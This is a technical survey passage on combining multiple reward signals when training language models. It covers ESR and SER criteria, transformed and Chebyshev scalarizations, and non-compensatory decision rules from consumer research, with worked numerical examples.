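Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that choosing one criterion may be a mistake, because utility can depend on several timescales at once. Besides SER and ESR, they consider a criterion that applies the utility function to the rewards at each time step and adds up the results. This criterion concerns single steps, while ESR concerns whole episodes (complete runs of a task) and SER concerns averages over many episodes.

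Their example is a company with three workers and three toxic tasks. A large dose can injure a worker within a day, a moderate dose over a month, and a small dose over years. Every day the company assigns one worker to each task. Apart from random noise, the dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skills of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. S-shaped utility functions penalize doses above about 25 a day and 400 a month.

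If the company always gave the most toxic task to the most skilled worker and the least toxic one to the least skilled, the daily doses without noise would be 17.5, 10 and 8, all well under the daily threshold. Over 30 days, however, the most skilled worker would receive 525, far above the monthly threshold. This supports the main argument of Mertens and colleagues, because a schedule can stay under the daily threshold every day and still exceed the monthly one.

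Mertens and colleagues trained one policy for each of the three criteria and a fourth on the product of their utilities. The policy trained on daily utility mostly kept workers on the tasks that matched their skills. The ESR policy rotated the tasks and kept all three workers' monthly doses near 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily threshold. The SER policy protected the two more skilled workers by exposing the least skilled one, and the combined policy did this even more. They conclude that the company needs more workers or better protection, and that looking at ESR alone might have hidden this.

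The experiment supports the argument less well than the example does. It used a different training algorithm for each criterion, with three random seeds, and the ESR policy appears to be far from optimal by its own criterion. The monthly utility function gives each worker a score between 0 and 1 and adds the scores. Three workers with monthly doses of 400 score 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. If the least skilled worker always does the most toxic task, the monthly doses can be about 190, 120 and 1,680, which score about 1.98 in total. Daily noise largely averages out over a month, so the second allocation scores higher under ESR as well as SER. The difference between the two trained policies therefore probably comes from the algorithms and does not show that ESR protects the third worker.

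Multiplying the scores for the three timescales does not protect the badly exposed worker either. The workers' scores are still added within each timescale, so two safe workers can outweigh her. A company that wants everyone to be safe needs to build that requirement into its utility function, whatever timescales it uses.

Mertens and colleagues also describe optimizing several timescales at once as a gap in the literature. Two months earlier, Kim, Suh and colleagues had published a method that covers two of them. It maximizes

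$$G\big(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathbf{R})]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ is the total reward vector of an episode, $F$ gives one or more utilities for that episode, and $G$ combines their averages. If $F$ leaves the rewards unchanged, this is SER, and if $G$ is linear, it is ESR. An operator could use $F$ for what each user thinks of a conversation and a concave $G$ to keep any one of the average utilities from falling too low.

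### Training for single responses and conversations

If the user judges each response separately, ESR needs no special algorithm. The developer computes $u(\mathbf{r}(x,y))$ for each response and uses it as an ordinary reward. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum still applies, with this utility in place of the weighted reward.

In the three-response example with the uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, the utilities of A, B and C are 0, 0.4 and 0. A model trained on these utilities therefore writes B about 96% of the time, compared with 15.5% after training at equal weights. Reranking four candidates by the user's utility function also shows her B more often. She sees B whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 80% of the time, compared with about 1% of the time when the candidates are reranked by the equally weighted sum.

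The developer has to know $u$, and the rewards have to be on comparable scales. Taking the lower of two rewards makes little sense if one runs from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 10.

Conversations are harder because the utility of a turn can depend on earlier turns. Suppose a conversation has two turns, each with the same three possible responses, and the user's utility is the lower of her two total rewards. Writing B twice gives total rewards of (0.8, 0.8) and a utility of 0.8, while writing A and then C gives (1, 1) and a utility of 1. Tossing a coin between A and C at each turn gives an expected utility of only 0.5, because half the time the model writes the same response twice and the utility is 0.

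Peng and colleagues use the product of two rewards to show why a policy needs to depend on past rewards. In their example, one option will add (1, 1) and another will add (10, 0). If the agent considers only future rewards, the first option is better, because its product is 1 rather than 0. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second option is better.

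Standard reinforcement learning relies on adding the value of the present to that of the future, and nonlinear utility breaks this. As Roijers and colleagues noted in 2013, methods that avoid the problem have to store the reward accumulated so far. Peng and colleagues work out the resulting recursion. Let $s$ be the state, $\mathbf{R}$ the accumulated rewards and $t$ the number of steps left. Without discounting, the best achievable expected utility is

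$$V(s,\mathbf{R},t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\, \mathbf{R} + \mathbf{r}(s,a),\, t-1\big), \qquad V(s,\mathbf{R},0) = u(\mathbf{R}).$$

The utility function is applied only at the end, after all the rewards have been added up. Because $\mathbf{R}$ can take a huge number of values, Peng and colleagues round it down to a grid. They prove that, for smooth utility functions and a fixed number of rewards, the result is close to optimal and the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of states. But the grid grows quickly with the number of rewards. With 20 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a grid spacing of 0.1, it has about 40,000 points for two rewards and 320 billion for five.

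Kim, Suh and colleagues use neural networks that take the accumulated rewards as an input, so they do not have to list every value. They also spread the final utility over the steps, giving each one credit for the change it causes:

$$\tilde r_t = u(\mathbf{R}_t + \mathbf{r}_t) - u(\mathbf{R}_t).$$

These credits add up to the utility of the whole episode, apart from a constant. In the two-turn conversation, an essay in the first turn gets a credit of 0, because the total (1, 0) still has a utility of 0. In the second turn, a one-line reply then gets 1 and another essay gets 0.

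Kim, Suh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. The ESR policy served both groups in each of 100 episodes. The SER policy served only one group per episode and balanced the two only on average. In one episode, after the taxi had served the first group three times, the ESR policy switched to the second group, while the SER policy continued with the first. In a navigation task, SER gave higher average rewards, but they varied much more between episodes.

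ESR can make little difference for a user who prefers extreme outcomes, because linear weights already tend to select them. Kim, Suh and colleagues also tested a convex utility function that rewards specialization, using a simulated robot that can move in two directions. Their best ESR method scored 1,251, and ordinary training with all the weight on the second direction scored 1,221, with reported spreads of 18 and 28.

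Unlike the taxi, a language model could learn to follow a long response with a short one without a separate record of its rewards, because the whole conversation is normally in its context. But it will learn this only if training scores the whole conversation. If the developer applies the utility function to each turn and adds the results, writing B twice scores 0.8 and writing A then C scores 0, so the model learns to write B every time.

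### Transforming each reward before adding

Developers can get some of the benefit of a nonlinear utility function and keep the familiar weighted sum if they first transform each reward:

$$u(\mathbf{r}) = \sum_i w_i\, g_i(r_i).$$

If $g_i$ is concave, each further gain in a reward counts for less. Taking square roots, for example, leaves A at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1) but moves B to about (0.63, 0.63), above the line between them. B then has the highest weighted sum for every weight between 0.37 and 0.63.

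A developer has to transform the rewards before averaging them. If the developer averages the original rewards and then takes square roots, the even mixture of A and C scores about 0.71 on both rewards and beats B again.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derived a transformation for reward models trained on human comparisons. They call a response good on some quality if an annotator would prefer it to a reference response on that quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}})$. If the judgments on different qualities are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that a response is good on all of them is the product, and its logarithm is a sum:

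$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

This breaks the tie in their example with two qualities. The response that wins 90% of the time on both has a 0.81 probability of being good on both, against 0.45 for the response that wins 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. The independence assumption is hard to check, because training a separate reward model for each quality doesn't measure how the judgments depend on each other.

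The transformation does not always favour balance as strongly as a user might want. If the scores of A, B and C are log-odds and the reference response scores (0, 0), A has a probability of 0.366 of being good on both qualities and B has 0.358. If all the scores are five times as large, B's probability is 0.776 and A's is 0.497. The log-sigmoid curve is nearly straight over short distances, so when rewards differ only slightly, adding the transformed rewards is almost like adding the original ones.

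The transformed reward rises almost in a straight line far below the reference and quickly flattens above it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights and say that the references play a similar role to weights. If the reference for helpfulness is low, most responses soon exceed it and training concentrates on harmlessness. A slider could therefore move the references instead of the weights, which would let users set the level they consider good enough for each reward.

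They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two rewards. The baseline was a weighted sum of the rewards, with the best of nine weights they tried. They counted a response as a success if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both qualities. The transformed rewards did better than the baseline in reinforcement learning and in choosing the best of up to 191 responses, and the chosen responses had more balanced scores.

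Part of this improvement came from less exploitation of the reward models, because the transformation gave little extra reward for very high scores. In the tests with a single reward, models trained on the original scores relied more on lists and on advice to consult a professional. But the transformation also helped when the model stayed close to its starting point, where there is little exploitation, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues attribute that part of the improvement to balance. The measure of success also required responses to be both helpful and harmless, which is what the transformation optimizes. The transformation suits a user who wants both, but a user willing to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness might prefer the baseline.

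In a test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero made results worse. Each prompt's Bradley-Terry scores include an arbitrary constant. A curve such as the log-sigmoid is sensitive to that constant, unlike a linear sum, so each prompt needs its own reference.

### When the utility function is unknown

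A developer who does not know the user's utility function might offer a set of policies and let her choose. The average rewards are enough to decide which policies belong in the set under SER, but not under ESR. Hayes and colleagues show this with another pair of lotteries. One gives (−20, 1) or (20, 3) with equal chances. The other gives (0, 2) nine times out of ten and (5, 2) otherwise. Their averages are (0, 2) and (0.5, 2), so the second lottery dominates the first on average. But someone who needs at least 10 of the first reward has an even chance of getting it with the first lottery and no chance with the second.

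Hayes and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of outcomes. Their starting point is first-order stochastic dominance. For a single reward, $X$ dominates $Y$ if it is at least as likely to exceed every level:

$$P(X > z) \ge P(Y > z) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

Hayes and colleagues extend this to reward vectors as ESR dominance and call the undominated policies the ESR set. In the three-response example, the even mixture of A and C beats B on both averages, but neither distribution dominates the other, because only B can exceed 0.3 on both rewards in one response and only the mixture can exceed 0.9 on either. A set built for ESR should therefore keep both, whereas one built from average rewards would discard B. They tested an algorithm for learning the ESR set on bandit problems, in which the agent makes one choice at a time, so the test setting was very different from a language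 model.

*UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related idea from 2023, distributional Pareto optimality. A policy is optimal in this sense if no other policy stochastically dominates it. Any policy that maximizes the expected value of a strictly increasing utility function qualifies, so a developer can find such policies by training on a variety of utility functions.

UC-MOA applies this to language models. It starts with a library of utility functions, which are small neural networks whose output never falls when a reward rises. It trains them to differ in both value and slope, so that they represent different tastes. Adding a small multiple of the average reward then makes each function strictly increasing.

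Next, the method labels each stored response with the utility function under which it ranks highest relative to the other responses. It adds that function's number to the prompt and trains the model to reproduce the response. Later rounds do the same with good responses that the model generates. A user can choose a function by giving a preference vector or by scoring a few example responses, and the model then receives that function's number.

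Cheng and colleagues prove that the resulting policies are distributionally Pareto-optimal, but they assume that the model already maximizes the expected utility of each function. The proof relies mostly on this assumption, which the training does not guarantee. In the first round, a poor response that ranks at the 20th percentile under one function and lower under the rest still gets that function's number, so the model learns to imitate it. The model can also learn which responses suit a utility function best without learning to write the best response for it.

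Choosing a function from a preference vector could also give users with quite different tastes the same function. The method turns the vector into target rewards and picks the function that gives those rewards the highest value, so a function whose values are generally high could win for many users. Scoring examples avoids part of this problem because it picks the function whose values come closest to the user's own scores.

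In a user study, 12 people compared responses to five prompts and chose the better one on both humour and helpfulness. They preferred UC-MOA to Rewards-in-Context, a method that puts target scores in the prompt, in 46 of 60 comparisons. This is one of the few tests in which people judged single responses, as ESR requires. Cheng and colleagues report a very small p-value, but their test treats the 60 votes as independent, and the result could depend heavily on the choice of just five prompts.

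The larger UC-MOA comparison plots fronts of average rewards for a 7-billion-parameter model. UC-MOA's fronts lie outside those of three other methods, and on the assistant task it took 11.3 GPU hours, compared with 20.3 for Rewards-in-Context and 726.5 for training a separate model for each weight vector. But average rewards cannot show whether a model serves users who judge each response. On such a plot, a model that always wrote B would lie inside the front and look worse than one that switched between essays and one-line replies.

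## Decision rules that no weighted sum reproduces

The user who judges a response by the lower of its two rewards still gives every response a score and prefers the highest. People often choose by cruder rules. Someone who uses a wheelchair may reject every apartment without a lift, however low the rent. Decision researchers call a rule compensatory if a large enough gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another, and non-compensatory if it can't. Weighted sums with positive weights are compensatory, because the weights determine how large a gain on one attribute offsets a given loss on another.

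### Minimum levels and the first acceptable option

A conjunctive rule accepts an option only if it reaches a minimum level on every attribute. Einhorn proposed this rule in 1970 as an alternative to linear models of judgment. According to *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978), Einhorn showed that it was the more appropriate strategy when accepting a bad option has serious consequences.

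Suppose a user rejects any response that scores below 0.3 on either reward. In the three-response example, she rejects the essay A = (1, 0) and the one-line reply C = (0, 1). She accepts the two-paragraph answer B = (0.4, 0.4), which no weight vector selects.

Adding a cutoff to the weighted sum doesn't help. The user would accept a response scored (0.3, 0.3), and its weighted sum is 0.3 for any weights, so the cutoff can be at most 0.3. The weight on thoroughness must then be below 0.3 to reject A, but above 0.7 to reject C.

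A disjunctive rule, which accepts an option that is good enough on any one attribute, does not cause this problem here. A user who wants at least 0.9 on either reward would accept A or C, and every weight vector selects one of them.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) described a rule that also determines when to stop looking. He later named it satisficing. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so he takes the first offer of at least $15,000. When options have several attributes, each attribute has its own minimum, or aspiration level, and the person takes the first option that meets every minimum.

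A user does much the same when she presses "regenerate" until she gets a usable response. If a usable response scored (0.35, 0.35) comes up before B, she stops and never sees B, which is better on both rewards. No weighted sum with positive weights would choose the response she accepted over B. Stopping may still be sensible, because each further attempt takes time.

Simon notes that if people could measure their payoffs and the cost of searching in the same units, they could rank everything by a weighted sum of the two. He argues that people generally don't know these costs and have no weights for comparing the attributes. If he is right, a user setting a slider has to supply numbers that played no part in her decision.

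Training on a weighted sum can make this user's search longer. If the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, she needs three attempts on average to get B. After training at equal weights with $\beta = 0.1$, B's share falls to 15.5% and she needs 6.4 attempts. Simon expected aspiration levels to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find, so she might settle for an essay after several failures. A developer who saw only her final choice could conclude that she likes essays.

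### Elimination by aspects

Tversky proposed elimination by aspects in 1972. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, such as a hotel having at least three stars. A person picks an aspect, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other aspects until one option remains. In Tversky's version the order is random, but more important aspects are more likely to come up early. In *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009) review 132 articles on how shoppers narrow down their options, and note that many later researchers assume a fixed order instead of a random one.

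Suppose the user applies four standards: at least 0.3 on thoroughness, at least 0.3 on brevity, at least 0.9 on thoroughness and at least 0.9 on brevity. She is twice as likely to pick a given lower standard as a given higher one. A third of the time she picks a higher standard first, which leaves only A or only C. Otherwise she picks a lower standard first, which leaves B and one rival, and B then wins two times out of three. Overall she chooses B 44% of the time and A and C 28% each.

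A weighted sum cannot produce this pattern even with randomness added. With a uniform reference model, the KL-penalized optimum is a multinomial logit, the standard statistical model of random choice, with the weighted reward as the utility. At every weight, A or C is more likely than B. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that the multinomial logit is a special case of elimination by aspects, so elimination can produce the logit's choice probabilities and also others, such as those above.

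### Lexicographic choice

A lexicographic chooser ranks the attributes and picks the option that is best on the most important one, looking at the next attribute only to break a tie. If every attribute is a yes-or-no feature, a weighted sum can reproduce her choices exactly. Hauser and colleagues point out that when each feature has twice the weight of the one ranked just below it (4, 2, 1 for three features), no combination of lower-ranked features can make up for the lack of a higher-ranked one.

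The weights have to be steeper when attributes have more levels. If both rewards run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, one step of thoroughness must outweigh the whole range of brevity:

$$0.1\,w > 1-w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w > 0.909.$$

If the rewards vary in steps of 0.01, the weight must exceed 0.990. If they can take any value between 0 and 1, no weights work for every pair of responses.

Debreu showed in 1954 that no other real-valued utility function works in that case. Suppose there were one, $u(t,b)$, for a user who puts thoroughness $t$ before brevity $b$. For each $t$, she prefers $(t,1)$ to $(t,0)$, so there is a gap between $u(t,0)$ and $u(t,1)$. She prefers any response with a higher $t$ to both of these, so the gaps for different values of $t$ do not overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so each $t$ would have its own fraction. This is impossible because there are uncountably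 many values of $t$ between 0 and 1 but only countably many fractions.

This matters less in practice for a developer. Any finite list of responses has a smallest nonzero difference in thoroughness, so a weight on thoroughness close enough to 1 selects the lexicographic choice. That choice is at one end of the front, where linear weights work well. The user with two minimum levels is harder to serve, even though she has a utility function, equal to 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest.

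Strict lexicographic choice is also odd when rewards are continuous, because exact ties almost never happen and brevity would hardly ever count. A more realistic user ignores small differences in thoroughness, say up to 0.1, and then decides by brevity. Suppose three responses have (thoroughness, brevity) scores of P = (0.60, 0.10), Q = (0.52, 0.30) and R = (0.44, 0.50). She prefers Q to P and R to Q, because each is briefer than the one before and almost as thorough. But she prefers P to R, because a difference of 0.16 in thoroughness is too large to ignore.

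Her preferences are circular, so no utility function of any kind can represent them. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) showed in experiments that people's choices can be consistently and predictably circular under the right conditions. A reward model trained on her comparisons would still score all three responses, and those scores would contradict at least one of her choices.

### How often people screen

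Some of the evidence comes from process tracing, in which researchers record what people look at or say while they decide. Hauser and colleagues describe a study at MIT in which people sorted 100 descriptions of cars by whether they would consider buying them. They sorted the first 50 in silence, talked through the rest, and then explained their rules. Independent judges found that 76% of people had used a simple rule. Most people (87%) took less than eight seconds per car. An earlier process-tracing study of car choices classed 86% of people as non-compensatory, and 89% of people in a study of air conditioners screened out some options.

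Other researchers infer the rules from the choices alone. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, fitted a model in which a person first screens the options and then weighs the attributes of those that are left. They used a survey in which 302 respondents each saw 14 sets of six cameras and made a hypothetical choice of one camera or none from each set. Gilbride and Allenby estimated that 92% of the respondents screened on at least one attribute.

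That figure is less secure than it looks. Wamhoff and Baumgartner (2021), in *A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*, refitted a conjunctive screening model to the same survey and put the share at 72%. They also analyzed two surveys of students:

| Survey | Share who screen | Correct predictions with screening | Correct predictions without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 72% | 45.6% | 44.2% |
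| Printers | 68% | 58.5% | 56.3% |
| Smartphones | 82% | 62.0% | 58.2% |

The researchers tested the models' predictions on two choices per person that they had left out when fitting them. Screening improved the predictions slightly in all three surveys, by eight or nine choices out of 604 for cameras. Few people seem to have many requirements under this model. Of the camera respondents, 46% screened on one attribute, 21% on two and about 5% on more, and the most common requirement was a limit on price.

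People seem to combine screening with weighing more often than they eliminate options until one is left. In one commercial survey, *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* (2006) found that a model of screening followed by weighing fitted the data better than elimination by aspects. A user who chooses this way may have real weights, but they apply only to responses that pass her screen.

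All of these studies are about products, and comparing two chatbot answers is different from shopping among 32 satellite navigation devices. Hauser and colleagues, drawing on work by Payne, Bettman and Johnson among others, report that people are more likely to use simple rules when they have many options, many features and little time. With two answers and no hurry, people may do more weighing of one feature against another. But Hauser and colleagues also found that non-compensatory rules often predict choices well even in simple situations.

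People don't always keep to the limits they state. Market researchers have long asked respondents to name unacceptable features, with mixed success, because respondents then chose products that had them. A more natural way of asking worked better in a study of mobile phones, where people wrote an email to a friend who would buy a phone for them. One respondent set a budget of about $2,000 and a minimum camera resolution, ruled out pink, and named preferred brands and designs. Rules taken from such emails predicted people's choices three weeks later about as well as models fitted to earlier choices. A user could write the same mixture of limits and preferences in a prompt but couldn't express it with two sliders.

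### The case for linear models

If so many people screen, linear models ought to predict their choices badly, and they don't. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that compared human judges with weighted sums, including sums whose weights he and Corrigan had drawn at random in 1974, keeping only the signs sensible. These are the correlations with the true outcomes:

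| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

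Equally weighted sums predicted outcomes better than the judges did every time. Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing which attributes matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. A weighted sum combines them instead, and its exact weights matter little as long as more of each attribute predicts a better outcome.

Hauser and colleagues likewise conclude from research on shoppers that an additive model is "hard to beat" on predictive measures, even where people clearly screen. But these models are more flexible than a slider, because they usually give each level of an attribute its own value. They can subtract a huge amount for a score below 0.3 and treat all higher scores alike, which reproduces a conjunctive rule exactly if the cutoff on the total is suitable. Their success is therefore a better argument for transforming each reward before adding than for putting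 one weight on each raw reward.

Hauser and colleagues test for this by limiting how much more important one feature can be than another, typically to a ratio of 4. Additive models with that limit often predicted worse than non-compensatory ones.

### Why good predictions can still lead to bad choices

Dawes's argument depends on which options people choose between. If two attributes $X$ and $Y$ have equal variance, the sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have correlation

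$$\frac{4+5\rho}{5+4\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the attributes. Dawes gives the result for unrelated attributes, 0.80, and says that weighted sums generally agree as long as the attributes are not negatively correlated. At $\rho = 0.5$ the correlation between the sums is 0.93, but at $\rho = -0.8$ it is zero. Options on a Pareto front involve trade-offs, so with two rewards their scores are always negatively related. On a straight front $\rho$ is −1, and the two sums rank the options in exactly opposite orders.

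One of Dawes's examples comes close to this problem. The Denver police wanted a new bullet, and policymakers could not agree how to weight its power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and harm to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman used equal weights and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on every count. Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were on the Pareto front, so any weighting would have picked one of them. The weights still determine which of the eight is chosen.

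A weighted sum can predict values closely and still choose the wrong option, as the formula from the ellipse experiment shows. The experimenters calculated the value of an ellipse from its size, eccentricity and grayness as $ij + jk + ik$, and an equally weighted sum correlated 0.97 with the result. Under the same formula, the three specialists in the earlier example are worth 0, because each scores on only one reward, and the balanced response, which scored (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), is worth 0.27. The equally weighted sum ranks the balanced response last, although it is the only response with any value.

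The same thing happens with the user who wants at least 0.3 on both rewards. Among A, B and C, an equally weighted average ranks the only response she accepts last. Yet if responses were spread evenly over all pairs of scores between 0 and 1, the same average with a cutoff at 0.53 would agree with her about 84% of the time.

Training makes such cases more common because it removes responses that score poorly on every reward and leaves those that trade one reward against another. A weighted sum and the user's rule can then disagree about the response she gets, whereas in a random sample most of their disagreements may concern responses nobody would pick.

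In a study of satellite navigation devices, buyers on average valued the Magellan brand above Garmin, so an additive model predicted that switching a device from Garmin to Magellan would raise its market share. A non-compensatory model, which predicted new choices slightly better, implied that the switch would lower it. In that model, only 12% of people screened on brand, and 82% of those wanted Garmin, while brand made no difference to whether the others considered a device. *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2005) likewise found that its screening models predicted as well as linear ones but could forecast different choices and market shares.

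A developer therefore learns little about a user's rule from how well a weighted sum predicts the user's ratings of ordinary responses. The developer learns more by asking the user to choose among responses like A, B and C. If the user picks B, the developer can raise A's thoroughness and C's brevity further and ask again. A user with a compensatory rule will eventually switch if the scores can go high enough, while one who insists on a minimum of both thoroughness and brevity will keep choosing B.

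## Chebyshev and smooth Chebyshev scalarization

A user who keeps choosing B can still steer with a slider if the developer changes how the weights combine the rewards. Chebyshev scalarization, also spelled Tchebycheff, starts from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$ made up of the best achievable value of each reward. It multiplies each reward's shortfall from the ideal by a weight and keeps only the largest product. The winner is the outcome for which that number is smallest:

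$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \; \max_i \; w_i (z_i - v_i).$$

In the three-response example, the ideal point is (1, 1), which no response reaches. At equal weights, B = (0.4, 0.4) falls short by 0.6 on both rewards, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.3. The essay A matches the ideal on thoroughness but falls short by 1 on brevity, which gives 0.5. The one-line reply C also gets 0.5, so B is the best of the three. If the model may mix responses and developers look at averages, the even mixture of A and C gets 0.25 and again beats B.

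In the drawing with one reward on each axis, outcomes with the same Chebyshev score lie on an L-shaped line instead of a straight one. Lowering the score moves the corner of the L towards the ideal point, and the weights determine the direction. The corner can reach into a dent in the front, where a straight line cannot. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem that Choo and Atkins published in 1983. For a front of any shape, some weight vector selects a given outcome if and only if no other achievable outcome is better on every reward.

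Moving the slider can still leave the response unchanged. If the model must always give the same response at a given weight, B is best for every weight on thoroughness between 0.375 and 0.625, A is best above that range, and C is best below it.

### Aiming at a particular point

On a continuous front, the weighted shortfalls are normally equal at the optimum. If one were larger than the others, moving along the front to reduce it would cost only rewards that had room to spare. To reach a point $\mathbf{v}$ on the front, one therefore sets each weight in inverse proportion to the shortfall there:

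$$w_i = \frac{1/(z_i - v_i)}{\sum_j 1/(z_j - v_j)}.$$

If a user wants average rewards of (1/3, 2/3) on the straight front from A to C, the shortfalls are 2/3 and 1/3, so the Chebyshev weights are (1/3, 2/3). On this front, the weight on thoroughness always equals the share of essays. The user who entered her preferred proportions as linear weights and got only one-line replies would get the mixture she wanted by using the same numbers as Chebyshev weights.

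When the achievable averages form a convex set, as they do here, Chebyshev scalarization adds no new average outcomes. It does give each point on a flat stretch of the boundary its own setting, whereas linear weights leave those points tied.

On the quarter-circle front, the right Chebyshev weights happen to be close to the proportions the user has in mind. If she cares twice as much about a percentage gain in the second reward as in the first, her best point is (0.577, 0.816), which requires Chebyshev weights of about (0.30, 0.70). If she enters (1/3, 2/3), she gets (0.6, 0.8). By her own utility function, this is as bad as lowering both rewards by 0.08%, compared with 2.4% when she enters the same numbers as linear weights. The error could be larger on other fronts, because Chebyshev weights set the ratio between the shortfalls in the two rewards, not an exchange rate or a proportion. For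 example, weights of (0.75, 0.25) on helpfulness and harmlessness specify a shortfall in helpfulness one third as large as the shortfall in harmlessness.

The formula divides by zero at the ends of the front. The essay, for example, has no shortfall in thoroughness. To avoid this, Lin et al. and Qiu et al. place the ideal point slightly beyond the best achievable values. With a margin of 0.01, the essay's weights are about (0.99, 0.01).

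The formula also assumes that the user names a point on the front. If she names one below it, the method returns the point where the line from the ideal through her point meets the front. For example, if she asks for averages of (0.4, 0.4) when mixing is possible, she gets (0.5, 0.5), which is an improvement if she cares only about averages.

### Ties and the augmented form

The Chebyshev score depends only on the largest weighted shortfall, so improving any other reward leaves it unchanged. Suppose the model can also write a response D = (0.4, 0.7), as thorough as B and much briefer. D dominates B, so B is now only weakly Pareto-optimal. But at equal weights both have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.3, so an algorithm may still return B.

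If only one outcome is optimal for the given weights, it is Pareto-optimal. Qiu and colleagues also prove that some set of positive weight vectors yields all the Pareto-optimal policies and none that are only weakly Pareto-optimal, but they don't tell the developer which vectors are in that set.

The usual remedy is the augmented form, which adds a small multiple of the weighted sum:

$$\max_i \, w_i(z_i - v_i) \;+\; \rho \sum_i w_i (z_i - v_i).$$

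With $\rho = 0.05$, D scores 0.3225 and B scores 0.33, so D wins. The added term makes the rule slightly compensatory. With two rewards at equal weights, a loss of one unit in the reward that is further behind is accepted if the other gains more than 21 units. The rule can no longer reach points on the front where such steep trades are available. A larger $\rho$ makes the rule behave more like a weighted sum, but $\rho$ can be much larger than 0.05 in the three-response example, where B wins at equal weights until $\rho$ reaches 2.

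### Smoothing the maximum

The maximum can also slow training, because its gradient depends only on the reward with the largest weighted shortfall. A training step that improves thoroughness can leave brevity furthest behind, and the next step may then undo part of the first. Lin and colleagues show training paths that zigzag towards the target for this reason. For convex problems, the number of steps needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ can grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ for a smooth function. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 can take 10,000 steps instead of 100.

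They replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

$$g_\mu(\mathbf{v}) = \mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i (z_i - v_i)}{\mu}\right).$$

The result is never below the true maximum and never more than $\mu \log m$ above it. All rewards now contribute to the gradient, and $\mu$ controls how evenly. If the weighted shortfalls are 0.30 and 0.25, the first gets 62% of the emphasis at $\mu = 0.1$ and 99% at $\mu = 0.01$. (The gradient also multiplies each share by the user's weight.)

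Because every shortfall affects the score, any optimum for strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal, and D beats B without an extra term. Qiu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies in reinforcement learning.

Too much smoothing brings back the problem that Chebyshev scalarization solves, because the formula approaches a weighted sum plus a constant as $\mu$ grows. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is a threshold for $\mu$ below which the smooth version can reach the whole front. Among A, B and C, the threshold is about 0.61, and above it no weights select B.

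On a convex front every $\mu$ works in principle, but the settings move. On the line from A to C, setting the derivative of $g_\mu$ to zero gives the share of essays as

$$t = w + \mu \log \frac{w}{1-w},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. A weight of 1/3 gives 33% essays without smoothing, 26% at $\mu = 0.1$ and none at $\mu = 0.5$. At $\mu = 0.5$ the whole front is squeezed between weights of about 0.34 and 0.66. The aiming formula is therefore accurate only when $\mu$ is small, which is also when training is hardest.

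Lin and colleagues tested the smooth version by training one network to label objects in images, estimate depth and find the orientation of surfaces. Compared with separate networks for the three tasks, plain Chebyshev training was 5.7% worse on average, an equally weighted sum was 0.9% better, and the smooth version was 8.5% better. On a molecular dataset with 11 tasks, all three methods did far worse than separate networks, though the smooth version's drop was the smallest.

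They also trained models to produce the whole Pareto front for each of 11 test and engineering problems. The smooth version came closest to the true front on ten of them, and linear weights came closest on the other, the design of a hatch cover. The smooth version's advantage was sometimes large. On one synthetic problem, its missing hypervolume was 0.007, compared with 0.226 for linear weights. In the engineering problems, such as disk brake design, the designer needs a single design and can't use a random mixture of two.

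No single $\mu$ was best for every problem. A value of 0.1 worked best for the disk brake and 0.5 for the hatch cover. For a rocket injector, $\mu = 1$ left a larger gap (0.032) than the plain maximum did (0.027).

### Average rewards or single responses

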